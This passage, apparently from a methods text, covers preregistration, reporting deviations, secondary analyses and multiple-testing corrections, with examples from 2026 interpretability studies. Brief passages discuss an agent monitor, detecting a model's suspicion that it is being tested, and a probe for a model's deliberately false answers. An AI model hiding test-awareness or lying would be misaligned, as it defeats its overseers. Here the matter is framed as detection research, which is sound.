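The correlations barely weakened in the new families, so the search for a good statistic probably didn't produce them by itself. They are evidence for a revised hypothesis about one model's autoencoders, but they don't change the result of the original test. The abstract comes closest to rescuing the original hypothesis, because it reports the new statistic and leaves out the failed test. The main text discloses the failure and calls it a falsification of the original endpoint, but many readers won't read past the abstract.

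### A cut-off that caught almost nothing

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, with modified versions that no longer refuse requests. Each version made 5,400 predictions about whether a Polish share would rise or fall the following week and stated its confidence. Fafuła registered three hypotheses. The first, that the modified versions would be more optimistic, was correct. They predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

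The second prediction was that the modified versions would express low confidence, defined as 0.45 or below, less often than the originals. But none of the four versions did so in more than 0.2% of its decisions, and neither version of Gemma ever did. The modified Qwen did so less often than the original by 0.15 percentage points, or about eight decisions in 5,400. The interval, from −0.24 to −0.06, excludes zero, so a rule based only on significance would have counted the prediction as confirmed for Qwen. Fafuła sensibly reports the prediction as not confirmed.

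The models hardly used that part of the scale, so that isn't evidence against the prediction either. After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a cut-off of 0.60 instead. At that cut-off, the share of low-confidence answers rose from 16% in the original Gemma to 30% in the modified one, the opposite of what Fafuła had predicted. Qwen still gave almost no low-confidence answers. Fafuła labels this analysis exploratory, so it doesn't refute the registered prediction.

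A plan can prevent this problem by setting a minimum number of cases, below which the verdict is undefined. For example, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of a monitor for AI agents, had no cases to count. Its frozen protocol prohibited calculating precision from zero cases, so the researchers could not report 100% precision on the grounds that there were no false positives.

Fafuła's third prediction was that the modified versions would use fewer words of doubt when commenting on their own decisions. The plan required Fafuła to freeze a list of these words in a named file before the run. Fafuła never created the file and only settled the list afterwards, so the prediction was demoted to exploratory status. The results show how much the list mattered:

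| Change in the number of listed words per 100 words | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty only | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Words of uncertainty and concessions such as "although" | +0.43 | −1.17 |

Both models' results fit the prediction with the shorter list, but Gemma's results contradict it with the longer one. Fafuła could have chosen either list after the run, so neither result confirms the prediction, but the pattern would be worth retesting with a list frozen in advance.

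### When a deviation improves the test

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that deviating from a preregistered plan can make a conclusion more valid. A deviation can also raise or lower the severity of the test, which is roughly how likely the test is to expose a false claim. The reasons he discusses for deviating include unforeseen events, mistakes in the plan and assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

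Fafuła's plan treated every combination of share and week as a separate case. But shares often rise and fall together, so predictions for the same week aren't independent. Fafuła instead calculated the intervals as if only the 18 weeks were independent, which usually widens the intervals and makes a false positive less likely. As part of the same deviation, Fafuła also replaced the consensus of five answers with the individual answers, which isn't inherently more cautious. Readers could have judged the effect of the deviation more easily if the registered analysis had appeared alongside the new one.

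Fafuła also discarded a full run of one modified model after finding that a faulty template had garbled its instructions. The discarded data had already passed the gate for extending the study to more shares, so Fafuła checked the gate again with the new data, which also passed.

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, classify repairs by the kind of defect and by whether the researchers had already collected data. Their examples come from three of their own studies, in which a language model proposes rules and a program checks them:

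- One program crashed after 37 pairs of test problems because it didn't replace unsolvable problems in the held-out half, as the plan required. They fixed the code and kept the earlier data after checking that all 37 held-out problems were solvable. Readers can rerun the check.
- A trial run in another study led them to discover that any acceptable payment scheme would cost at least 60 units, when the budget was only 50. If they had gone ahead, every proposal would have failed, and they might have wrongly concluded that language models can't design payment schemes.
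- In the third study, a bug gave every proposal the same score without causing an error. They caught it during a trial run.

Chen and colleagues prohibit any change to criteria, thresholds or scoring once data exist. This seems right for thresholds but is harder to defend for scoring, because there is no benefit in keeping a score known to be wrong. They argue that when a program has measured something incorrectly from the start, no later check can show that the data are sound. The safest remedy is to correct the program and collect new data. They admit that their evidence is limited to three cases, which they classified themselves. They also don't explain how to choose replacement values, such as the new budget of 100.

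*Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of post-quantum encryption, started again in this way. Its plan required the researchers to stop if a test disagreed with the known answer in even one case. The frozen code ignored one type of disagreement, so it reported no problem and carried on. The researchers followed the written rule, discarded the run and registered a new version. Xu and Chen had used their frozen code to settle an ambiguous rule, but code shouldn't override a clear rule like this one.

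### How to report a deviation

Willroth and Atherton's 2024 guide for psychologists, *Best Laid Plans*, includes a template table for reporting deviations from a preregistered plan. The table has entries for the original wording, what changed, why, when, and the likely effect on how readers should interpret the results.

To find every deviation, the researcher has to compare each item in the plan with what she did. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), this comparison found statistical tests chosen after data collection and registered measures that the researchers never reported. Omissions like these are easy to miss because nothing in the results points to them. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* lists among its deviations three planned conditions that the researchers didn't run. They also reran a condition they had set up incorrectly and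 kept the faulty version in the paper with a label.

Suppose the truth probe passes, but the researcher then notices that some cities appear in both the fitting data and the held-out data under different spellings, such as Kiev and Kyiv. Her report might include this entry:

| Item | Her entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Removed 12 of the 200 held-out statements |
| When | Two days after the main run |
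| What she had seen | All the results |
| Why | The plan allowed no city in both sets, but the frozen split missed alternative spellings |
| Result before the change | Probe 71.0% (64.7% to 77.3%), words-only classifier 64.0%: pass |
| Result after the change | Probe 70.2% (63.7% to 76.8%), words-only classifier 63.8%: fail |
| How to check | The list of duplicates and the script that finds them |

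She made this change after seeing the results, but it makes the test more valid, because earlier exposure to those cities could have raised the probe's score. It also makes the data match her written plan. She should report both results and not claim the probe passed. If the correction had turned a failure into a pass, readers would have more reason to suspect she had gone looking for it, and she would do better to test the probe again on new statements.

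## What a secondary analysis may claim

Suppose the truth probe fails its registered test but does well on negated statements, which the researcher had also planned to test. She should report that result, but she can't use it to claim that the probe passed. How much she may claim depends on how many other tests she ran, when she settled on them and what data she had already seen by then.

### Primary and secondary outcomes in clinical trials

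A trial's primary outcome is the measurement that decides whether the treatment worked, such as survival after two years. Secondary outcomes, such as days spent in hospital, support the main result or answer further questions. The guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (ICH E9, 1998), shared by drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the US, recommends a single primary outcome for most trials. It also recommends keeping secondary outcomes few and defining them in the protocol. Under the guideline, changing the primary outcome after learning who received which treatment is almost always unacceptable.

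The US drug regulator, the FDA, sets stricter rules in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Before a company can claim a benefit on a secondary outcome, it must show an effect on the primary one, and its trial plan must limit the risk of a false positive across both. The FDA treats all other outcomes as exploratory.

The number of tests is one reason for these limits. Another is that researchers choose the sample size to suit the primary outcome, so a secondary result may depend on only a few events. The ELITE trial (1997) compared two heart-failure drugs, losartan and captopril, in 722 older patients. The drugs did equally well on kidney function, the primary outcome, but 17 patients died on losartan and 32 on captopril (p = .035). A second trial made death the primary outcome and enrolled 3,152 patients. In that trial, 280 died on losartan and 250 on captopril, a difference that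 could easily be due to chance. The survival benefit in the first trial was probably a false positive.

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the registered ones without telling readers. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trial reports in five leading medical journals against the trials' protocols or registry entries. On average, a report correctly presented 76% of its registered primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without declaring them. Goldacre and colleagues sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

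Editors at one of the journals objected that registry entries can be vague or out of date. The audit also counted discrepancies but did not establish whether each one made a treatment look better. Even so, a reader who sees a significant secondary outcome needs to know whether it was one of three planned outcomes or one of thirty the researchers looked at.

### Correcting for several tests

Suppose the truth probe passes its primary test, and the researcher has five planned secondary tests. The Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ .05/5 = .01 for each. Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with .05/5, the second with .05/4, the third with .05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure.

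To see why this works, suppose three of the five effects don't exist. When Holm's procedure first accepts one of these three, all three are still on the list, so the p-value threshold is at most .05/3. The chance that any of the three meets that threshold is at most 3 × .05/3, or 5%.

In fixed-sequence testing, she instead ranks her hypotheses in the plan and tests each at the full 5% level, again stopping at the first failure. She needs no correction because she can make a false claim only by getting past the first non-existent effect in her list, which happens at most 5% of the time. These invented results show how much the choice of method matters:

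| Secondary test, in planned order | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statements | .011 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Statements about rivers | .030 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A larger model | .20 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Statements in French | .004 | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| Average over all tokens | .015 | Fail | Pass | Not tested |

She can't claim the French result under the fixed sequence, although it has the lowest p-value, because she ranked it below a test that failed. She has to choose the method and the order before she sees the results, or she could pick whichever combination supports the claims she wants to make.

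A researcher can also require the primary test to pass before she applies either method to the secondary tests. If the primary effect doesn't exist, she reaches the secondary tests at most 5% of the time. If it does exist, the method she applies limits the risk of a false positive among them, so the overall risk stays at or below 5%. If the primary test fails, she can still report the secondary estimates and their intervals, but none of them counts as confirmatory.

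A claim that requires every test to pass needs no correction for multiple testing, because each added test makes a false positive less likely, though it also makes a real effect easier to miss.

Some researchers limit the family-wise error rate to 5% separately for each family of tests. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) did this in *The record is part of the task*, a study of text classifiers given different records of the same events. For US vehicle recalls, they compared classifiers given the manufacturer's summary of the defect, its account of the consequences or its description of the remedy. They made this comparison under four conditions, with 42 tests in four families, and applied Holm's correction within each family.

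Separate budgets made little difference here. The corrected values imply that most of the original p-values were about .0002 or lower, close to the smallest the method could produce. They would have passed even a Bonferroni correction across all 42 tests, which requires p ≤ .0012.

With separate budgets, a new family doesn't change the thresholds of the earlier ones, so a researcher can add analyses without making the test of her primary result stricter. But each new family raises the chance of at least one false positive in the paper as a whole. With five independent families at 5% each, that chance is about 23%, as it was for the five health outcomes. The researcher also chooses how to group the tests, and this affects the thresholds. With 20 tests in one family, the smallest p-value has to be .0025 or lower, but with four families of five it only has to be .01 or lower. Like any correction,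 separate budgets don't account for tests that the researcher didn't record.

### A study that fixed its own conclusions

Panossian (2026) registered both what *Does the way we write a theory change the program* could conclude and how it would test the hypotheses. The study, SPECFORM, tested whether the layout of a written theory affects how consistently language models turn it into a program. It concerns the models' output, not their internal workings, but its rules would suit an interpretability study equally well.

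Panossian wrote five short accounts based on psychological theories, such as how people judge where a memory came from. Each account came in two formats with the same propositions, one as connected prose and the other as a list with labels for what to hold fixed, what to change and how the output should respond. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turned each account into a program of 11 equations. With 16 blocks, two formats, two models and five accounts, the study needed 320 requests.

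Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with a signed timestamp and OpenTimestamps. A random number that NIST published later determined which format went into each of the two anonymous slots in a block. The same number generated code names that appeared in the prompts, so Panossian couldn't have sent those exact prompts before sealing the plan. This is better evidence than a timestamp alone, but it doesn't rule out earlier runs with other code names.

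The analysis changed the programs' inputs and recorded how their outputs responded. The first hypothesis (H1) concerned changes to one input, and the second (H2) concerned changes to two inputs at once. For each hypothesis there were two main outcomes. The first was the reduction in distance between the two models' programs for the same account,

M = 2(d_prose − d_labels)/(d_prose + d_labels),

where d is the average distance under each format. If the distance falls from 3 to 2, for example, M is 0.4. The second outcome, G, was how often a program was closer to the other model's version of the same account than to programs for different accounts. Chance is 0.5.

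Panossian applied 27 criteria to both hypotheses on two scales, raw responses and ranks, for a total of 27 × 2 × 2 = 108 checks. The criteria included minimum values for both outcomes, significance tests and controls. The joint hypothesis would count as supported only if all 108 checks passed, but only 19 did.

| Hypothesis and scale | M (bar 0.15) | p-value for M | G (bar 0.80) | Criteria passed |
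|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, raw | 0.031 | .399 | 0.516 | 4 of 27 |
| H1, ranks | −0.038 | .847 | 0.523 | 3 of 27 |
| H2, raw | 0.517 | .0013 | 0.469 | 6 of 27 |
| H2, ranks | 0.069 | .028 | 0.503 | 6 of 27 |

Only one of the study's 20 significance tests passed a correction for all 20. It tested H2 on the raw scale, where M was 0.517, which would mean about 41% less distance if every block had the same reduction. The 16 random assignments could have come out in 65,536 ways, and only 82 of them would have given an average at least this high. Holm's and Bonferroni's corrections give the same answer, because the next smallest p-value, .028, is far above Holm's threshold of .05/19.

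On the rank scale, however, the same reduction was 0.069, less than half the required 0.15. Panossian offers two explanations and can't decide between them. A few blocks with very large values may have inflated the raw result, or ranking may compress the ratio and make the threshold harder to reach. Panossian thought of the second explanation only after seeing the results. The plan required both scales to agree so that a result like this would not count as support.

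The plan also specified what Panossian could write in each case:

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| All 108 checks pass | A fixed statement in plain language and a fixed technical one, with nothing added |
| The run is valid but at least one check fails | "The registered renderer-effect hypothesis was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions", then every failed criterion and every estimate with its p-value |
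| The run is invalid | A statement that the study was invalid, the reason, and no confirmatory conclusion |

Another table gave the interpretation of mixed results. If M improved and G didn't, the programs had moved closer together but not enough to tell the accounts apart. If the two scales disagreed, the conclusion depended on the scale. Both patterns occurred for H2, and neither supported it.

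The secondary analyses were "non-gating", meaning they could not change the verdict in either direction. If the main test failed, Panossian could not present any of them as "a partial or consolation finding" and could use them only to describe the failure. One was useful for this because it showed that 68% to 96% of the responses on each output were exactly zero. The programs ignored most of the changes to their inputs, so there was often little for the two formats to affect.

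Panossian mostly kept to these rules. Panossian states the failed verdict first and repeats it often, but the abstract still gives the one striking result more space than any other test. Panossian also reports adding no analysis after seeing the outcomes, yet a later section describes robustness checks made after the unblinding, including four attempts to explain the striking result as an artefact. The checks were sensible, but Panossian should have listed them as post hoc.

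The fixed wording also left more room for judgement than it seems to. H2 failed one of its 13 validity checks because three runs of the analysis timed out and had to start again. Panossian says that failing this check makes a run invalid under the plan, and the study's software recorded "INVALID". But Panossian classified the run as valid because the timeouts came before the program read any data and all 1,280 file hashes still matched.

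That is a reasonable view of the data, but it departs from the written rule. Under the rule, there would have been no scientific conclusion about H2, and the striking result would not have counted. The joint hypothesis would still have lacked support because H1 failed. Xu and Chen treated a similarly harmless lapse much more severely when they dropped the labels from five successful claims. A plan that fixes the conclusion for each outcome also needs an exact rule for deciding which outcome occurred.

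### Values that a model never writes down

Merin's study of arithmetic illustrates these distinctions in a project with dozens of analyses. It examined whether a language model computes an intermediate value that it never writes. For example, if Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, the question is whether the model computes 60 before it answers 47.

A probe can't settle this alone, because it may be reading traces of the two original numbers and combining them itself. Merin therefore used minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, and put each candidate value through three main tests:

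- The value had to be easier to read than it would be if the model held only separate copies of the input digits.
- It had to follow the operation. In matched problems where Maya either receives or gives away stickers, the activations should favour the sum in the first case and the difference in the second.
- It had to affect the output. Merin replaced the part of the activation that represented the value with the corresponding part from another problem, an intervention called a clamp, and checked whether the answer changed to match.

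Merin checked the clamp on a question with a known intermediate step, which asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a given city is located. The model never writes the country's name. Replacing its representation of the country with another country's at the city's token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, Merin could read the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from the twelfth layer onwards, but replacing the representation there did not change the answer.

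The main application was to Ouro-1.4B, the looped model. The intermediate value passed the first two tests just before the last digit of the answer, but the signal was weak. On problems that required addition, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in the activations and the difference explained 0.4%. On problems that required subtraction, the figures were 0.1% and 0.8%. The data also can't show whether the model computed the sum first or worked out the answer and then added the last number back.

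The pre-registered rule for the third test compared the effects of replacing the sum and replacing the difference, and gave the verdict "NOT-USED". A later study on small models found this comparison weak, because replacing the difference changed the answer about as often as replacing the true value. In a post hoc analysis, Merin then compared the clamp with a random replacement. The clamp changed the answer in about 4% of pairs and the random replacement in 0.3%, a result that would be "UNCLEAR" under the rule's thresholds.

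The paper keeps the registered label in its table but describes the question as unresolved in the abstract. This seems the right way to handle a verdict from a weak test, because a non-gating analysis can justify less confidence in the verdict but can't replace it.

The second application concerned a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that models compute intermediate answers only while writing out their reasoning. Merin tested Qwen2.5-7B on problems it answered directly. One experiment replaced all the activations at five positions between the equation for the intermediate value and the token just before the answer. If the model carried that value forward by itself, the answer should have changed predictably, but it did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the token of an original number changed the answer in 88% to 90%. These results are consistent with Kudo and colleagues' claim.

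The answers within each pair were equal, so that experiment couldn't detect a final answer that the model had already worked out. A follow-up using pairs with different answers gave 8%, between the 2% threshold for absent and the 10% threshold for present, so Merin reports the result as "UNCLEAR". A post hoc analysis traced most of the effect to the equals sign just before the answer, which suggests where to look next but doesn't change the label.

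### A gain of 6.4 points

The same paper contains a simpler near miss, which concerns accuracy rather than anything inside the model. Ouro-1.4B's score on 200 school maths problems rose by 16.5 percentage points between its first loop and its fourth. Merin wanted to know whether the gain would hold on versions of such problems with new names and numbers, and set the threshold at half the original gain, or 8.25 points. Accuracy on 500 new versions rose from 2.8% to 9.2%, a gain of 6.4 points (interval 3.4 to 10.0), which was below the threshold.

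The registered verdict was "UNCLEAR", and Merin reports it without suggesting that the result nearly passed. The interval excludes zero, so extra loops probably help on the new versions, but this is a weaker claim than the registered one.

The bar may also have been poorly suited to these problems. The 500 new versions came from 100 original problems, on which the model's accuracy rose from 10% to 18%. That 8-point gain would also have missed the bar, and the new versions kept most of it. This comparison is post hoc and covers only 100 problems, so it can support choosing a better bar for a future study but not changing the verdict of this one. The date of the original bar is also less well supported than most dates in the paper, because Merin committed the plan before the run but didn't push it to the hosting service until later.

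### What the labels mean

Merin's status table defines four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Merin froze the rule in a commit before the run | Accuracy on new versions of maths problems: unclear |
| Rule before running | The analysis was post hoc, but Merin wrote the rule before seeing its result | A comparison of the sum with every other combination of the inputs: weakened the claim |
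| Exploratory | The code contained a decision rule before the data existed, but there was no frozen plan | The first minimal-pair tests on Ouro-1.4B: copied digit present |
| Pilot | The run helped to choose a design and had no decision rule | The first tests with cities and capitals: country used at the city's token |

Many entries need more than one of these labels. For example, Merin's first study of the intermediate value scored 0.118, below its bar of 0.15. Merin then ran a second study on new problems with a bar of 0.025, which the word problems passed. The table lists the second study as "Pre-registered; bar set after Study 1". "Pre-registered" alone would be accurate, but readers would not know that Merin had lowered the bar by five-sixths after the first study failed.

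Two studies from outside interpretability have similar schemes. Ihshaish and colleagues call an analysis "preplanned" if they defined it before inspecting any result, and a "prospective extension" if they added it later but specified it before seeing its own results. They call it "post hoc" if observed results prompted it. A fourth label, "prior-study design", covers analyses that follow the design of their earlier study of aircraft repair records.

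*Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied whether information about what a table's columns mean helps a model make predictions. It labels analyses by timing as "prespecified", "frozen extension", "post-result" or "retrospective", the last for reanalyses of published or released results. It describes their scope separately, using the terms "exploratory" and "replication".

That separation is useful because "exploratory" has no settled meaning. Merin uses it for analyses whose rule was in the code before the data existed, Ihshaish and colleagues for analyses prompted by results, and Panossian for secondary analyses registered before the experiment. A reader who compared the three papers only by this word would misjudge how much freedom each researcher had.

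Two questions give a clearer classification: when did the researchers fix the analysis, and which results had they seen by then?

| When they fixed the analysis | Results they had seen | Status | What it may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the original freeze | None from the study, apart from disclosed pilots | Pre-registered primary | The study's verdict |
| Before the original freeze | None from the study, apart from disclosed pilots | Pre-registered secondary | A confirmatory result if the primary test passed and the plan controlled for multiple tests; otherwise a description |
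| After the freeze, before its own results | Other results, but none from the data it uses | Prospective secondary, new data | A test of its own hypothesis, with no effect on the original verdict |
| After the freeze, before its own results | Other results from the same data | Prospective secondary, same data | Supporting evidence, which is weaker if the earlier results made the outcome predictable |
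| After its own results, or without a fixed rule | Its own | Post hoc | A hypothesis to test on new data |

Merin's second study belongs in the third row because it used new problems but a threshold chosen after the first study. "Rule before running" usually belongs in the fourth. One of Ihshaish and colleagues' prospective extensions also belongs there. They trained classifiers on recalls up to 2021 and tested them on later ones. They specified the test before running it, but they already knew that the defect summary worked best on a random split of the same recalls. The summary came first again, which is unsurprising but good evidence that the ranking holds over time.

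In one of the largest effects in their paper, classifiers that read a technician's report predicted which aircraft part needed replacing much better than those that read the customer's complaint, by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect is harder to categorize. The analysis is labeled a "prior-study design", but the label covers only the timing. The design came first, but the researchers had already published work on these repair records. The effect is far too large to be explained by that earlier work, but it should be treated as an extension of known results.

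In a study by Sheem and colleagues, the label "replication" could mislead because it covers a subset of measures chosen post hoc. For six health measures, the benefit of knowing which columns match across two health surveys fell from 0.070 to 0.018 as the model received more labelled examples. They selected these six after extending the analysis to 13 measures. With 256 examples, the benefit across all 13 was 0.014, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.042. They treat the trend in the six as a replication and the trend in the 13 as exploratory, and they disclose the timing beside these labels.

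The researcher could report the truth probe's secondary result like this: "The probe failed its registered test. In a planned secondary analysis, it beat the words-only classifier on negated statements. This does not change the verdict." If she had thought of negated statements only after the failure, she would replace "planned" with "post hoc" and say how many other kinds of statement she had tried.

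## How to add a method that arrives after the freeze

A researcher who freezes a plan commits to the tools she knows about at the time, and a better one may appear before she finishes. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool on 7 May that describes an activation in English.

The tool consists of two language models. The first reads an activation h and writes a description z, and the second tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training reduces the average error,

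L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. This rewards descriptions that carry information about the activation, though nothing in the formula requires them to be true. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released trained versions for popular open models, so anyone in the middle of a study of one of those models could try the tool at once.

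Trying a new tool often takes little time or money, because researchers can save activations and analyse them again. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) studied whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. Saving 62 activation vectors for each of 4,800 prompts took about ten minutes, cost 58 US cents and used 3.4 gigabytes. Fitting the 2,150 planned probes then took 35 minutes. Saved activations won't suit every tool. A natural language autoencoder, for example, reads only the layer it was trained on, but a researcher who has saved many layers may well have the right one.

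Using a better tool is fine, but a researcher is most likely to look for one after her registered method has failed, and she can easily try several and report the one that works.

### The addendum

She can guard against this by treating the new tool as a small registered study attached to the old one:

1. Leave the original plan, code, results and verdict as they are.
2. Write an addendum, a separate document that she dates and freezes in the same way as the plan.
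3. List every result she has already seen, including any informal trials of the new tool.
4. Validate the tool on data that she won't use for the test.
5. Fix a threshold for the new tool before it sees the test data.
6. Run the test on fresh data if she can get it.
7. Report both verdicts side by side, whether or not the new tool passes.

The result is a prospective secondary analysis, with no effect on the primary verdict.

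Validation matters more for a new tool than for an old one because fewer people have had time to find its faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions sometimes contain false statements. When a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. They found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A researcher working on a different model should check whether these findings hold there.

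Some descriptions can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Nobody can observe what a model suspects, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. Signs of suspicion were more common in test conversations than in real use, and became less common after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, but it doesn't give an error rate for a single description.

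### An invented lie detector

Suppose the researcher with the truth probe starts another study. She tells a model to answer some questions honestly and others falsely, and fits a probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer. Her plan, frozen on 2 March, requires the lower end of the 95% interval for the AUROC to be above 0.70. On 400 test answers, half of them false, the probe scores 0.72, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.77, so it does not pass.

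In May, another team releases a natural language autoencoder for her model. She freezes this addendum on 1 June:

| Item | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Results already seen | The probe's verdict, its score at every layer, and 20 descriptions of old test answers |
| Tool | The exact version and layer, with ten descriptions per answer |
| Score | The share of descriptions that match a fixed list of words about lying |
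| Validation | On 100 separate honest answers about fraud, no more than 10% of descriptions may match the list |
| Test data | 400 answers to new questions, half of them false |
| Threshold | Lower end of the 95% AUC interval above 0.75, the score of a words-only classifier in a pilot |
| Other tools tried | None |
| Status | Secondary, with no effect on the verdict of the March plan |

The validation step checks that the tool doesn't just react to dishonesty as a topic. The tool passes, and it scores 0.83 on the new answers (interval 0.79 to 0.87), so it meets its own threshold.

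| She may write | She may not write |
|---|---|
| "The registered probe did not meet its threshold." | "The study confirmed its hypothesis with an improved method." |
| "A tool added after that result met a separate threshold on new answers." | "The registered study detected lying with an AUC of 0.83." |
| "The probe may have missed information that the later tool used." | "The probe failed because it was too simple." |
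| "The probe's interval includes values on both sides of 0.70." | "No linear probe can reach 0.70 on this model." |

She might also want to say that the new tool is better than the probe. The difference is 0.11, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.17 if the two samples are independent. But she didn't plan the comparison, and she tested the two tools on different questions. She could have planned it by stating in the addendum that she would also run the frozen probe on the new answers. She should use that run only to describe the difference between the tools. If she counted it as another attempt at the March threshold, a probe with a true AUC of 0.70 would have about a 5% chance of passing at least once, instead of 2.5%.

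### Five useless tools

The entry "Other tools tried" matters because each tool is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose she tries five tools that are no better than the threshold, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975⁵ = 0.119,

or about 12%. If she reports only the tool that passed, her readers will assume the risk was 2.5%.

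The 2.5% applies to a tool whose true score is exactly at the threshold. A tool that only guesses has a true AUC of 0.5 and would almost never pass a threshold of 0.75 with 400 answers. The full 12% risk therefore arises when the threshold is at chance, or when the tools are mediocre rather than useless. Tools tested on the same answers also tend to share some mistakes, which usually brings the risk below 12%.

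If she plans to test five tools, the Bonferroni correction requires the lower end of a 99% interval to be above the threshold, which brings the overall risk back to about 2.5%. The tool that scored 0.83 would still pass, because its 99% interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.88.

If she collects new answers, she can try all five tools on the old ones, choose the best, and then freeze an addendum and test only that tool on the new answers. She uses the old answers only to choose the tool, so the risk stays at 2.5%.

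### A test set that was used only once

Sion's study shows what can go wrong without fresh data. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, read descriptions of small networks of states and chose between two branches. A probe used the activation just before the answer to predict the second state on the branch the model did not choose. The probe had six candidates and had to be right on both problems in a related pair, so independent guesses would succeed on 1 in 36 pairs, or about 0.028.

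Sion developed the probe on one set of problems and kept another set sealed. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, including a classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice. According to its logs, Sion opened the sealed set once. On 293 pairs, the probe's success rate was 0.020 and the text classifier's was 0.195, so the verdict was "NOT MET". Sion then declared the test set "consumed" and ruled out using it to choose new methods.

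Later work on the development data showed that the probe couldn't find even labels printed in the prompt, because it represented each candidate by fixed word vectors instead of the model's activations at the label. A new probe that used those activations was right in about 69% of pairs. If Sion had tested this probe on the old test set, the failed prediction might have looked like a success.

But Sion could learn little about the rejected option from the higher score. Only two states existed at that depth, one on each branch, so a probe that recognised the chosen one could find the other by elimination. A method that did this scored 0.818 on the development data, and the new probe scored 0.688. Sion had already written and hashed a plan for testing the new probe, but suspended the plan before generating any test data. New data alone wouldn't have helped, because the target was faulty.

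Sion then designed new pairs of problems in which both candidates were on the rejected branch. Only one candidate led to a reward, and it was a different one in each problem of the pair. In the main condition, the candidates' activations were identical in both problems, so a method that used only those activations and the model's choice could be right at most half the time.

The first acceptance rule for this design was also wrong. It assumed that an uninformative probe would get both problems right 25% of the time. But an uninformative probe that always gives opposite answers to the two problems can reach 50%, and in Sion's simulation the rule accepted such a probe every time. Before collecting data, Sion replaced the rule with one that assessed each problem separately and accounted for the link between them. The new rule accepted uninformative probes 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, as intended.

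As a check, the new probe then had to identify a known label on the chosen branch with an accuracy of at least 0.80. It scored 0.399, so Sion treated its result on the rejected branch as inconclusive. After Sion collected 3,000 more problems and picked a layer using only this check, the probe scored 0.886 on families of problems it hadn't seen. On the rejected branch it scored 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557), and chance is 0.50. Sion labels that result exploratory because only the checks on the probe had a registered pass mark.

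Sion decided against a new sealed test. With about 600 families of problems, it would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, so failing to detect one would have been weak evidence that there was none. That is a good reason not to run a test that small, but a larger one seems to have been affordable. By the usual scaling, about 1,900 families would have raised the chance to 80%. At five problems per family, that is roughly 9,500 prompts, and Sion had already processed 4,800 for under a dollar.

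### Fifty more tasks

New data can also tempt a researcher to treat an addition as a continuation of the original test. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested whether a coding agent solves more tasks if its software keeps reminding it of its latest finding. The study concerns behaviour, but the same problem arises with extra prompts for a probe. After seeing the result on 48 tasks, Renor registered a test on 50 more:

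| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | +8.3 (−2.1 to +18.3) | Original primary test |
| Next 50 | 18 | 23 | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.7) | Primary test of the extension |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 (−8.3 to +6.3) | Secondary |

Renor gave the extension its own primary test rather than claiming from the first result that the reminder probably helped and only needed a larger sample. The four extra successes in the first set therefore couldn't count toward the second test. If Renor had added the new tasks to the old ones and tested the total at the 5% level, a useless reminder would have had two chances to reach significance, once at 48 tasks and once at 98, and the false-positive risk would have been about 8%.

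Neither difference is significant, and both are small compared with the noise. When Renor ran the agent twice without the reminder, 9 of the 48 tasks changed between solved and unsolved. The original test also has a weakness, because Renor settled its exact form only five minutes before committing the first results. Renor discloses this as a deviation.

Renor also used fresh data to test two unexpected patterns. On the first computing platform, 6 of 16 runs with the reminder leaked raw text from the model's private reasoning, compared with none of 16 without it (p = .0088). Renor wrote this hypothesis into the analysis code before looking at any reminder runs from a second platform. On that platform, 5 of 32 runs in each group leaked text, so the difference did not replicate. The second pattern, in how often the agent ran out of room before submitting, did not replicate either.

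Renor lists 21 other post hoc tests alongside the two that suggested these hypotheses. Five of the 23 had p-values below .05, and none remained significant after correction for all 23 tests. The list is useful because seeing only those five would have given readers a very different impression.

### Labels for thirteen amendments

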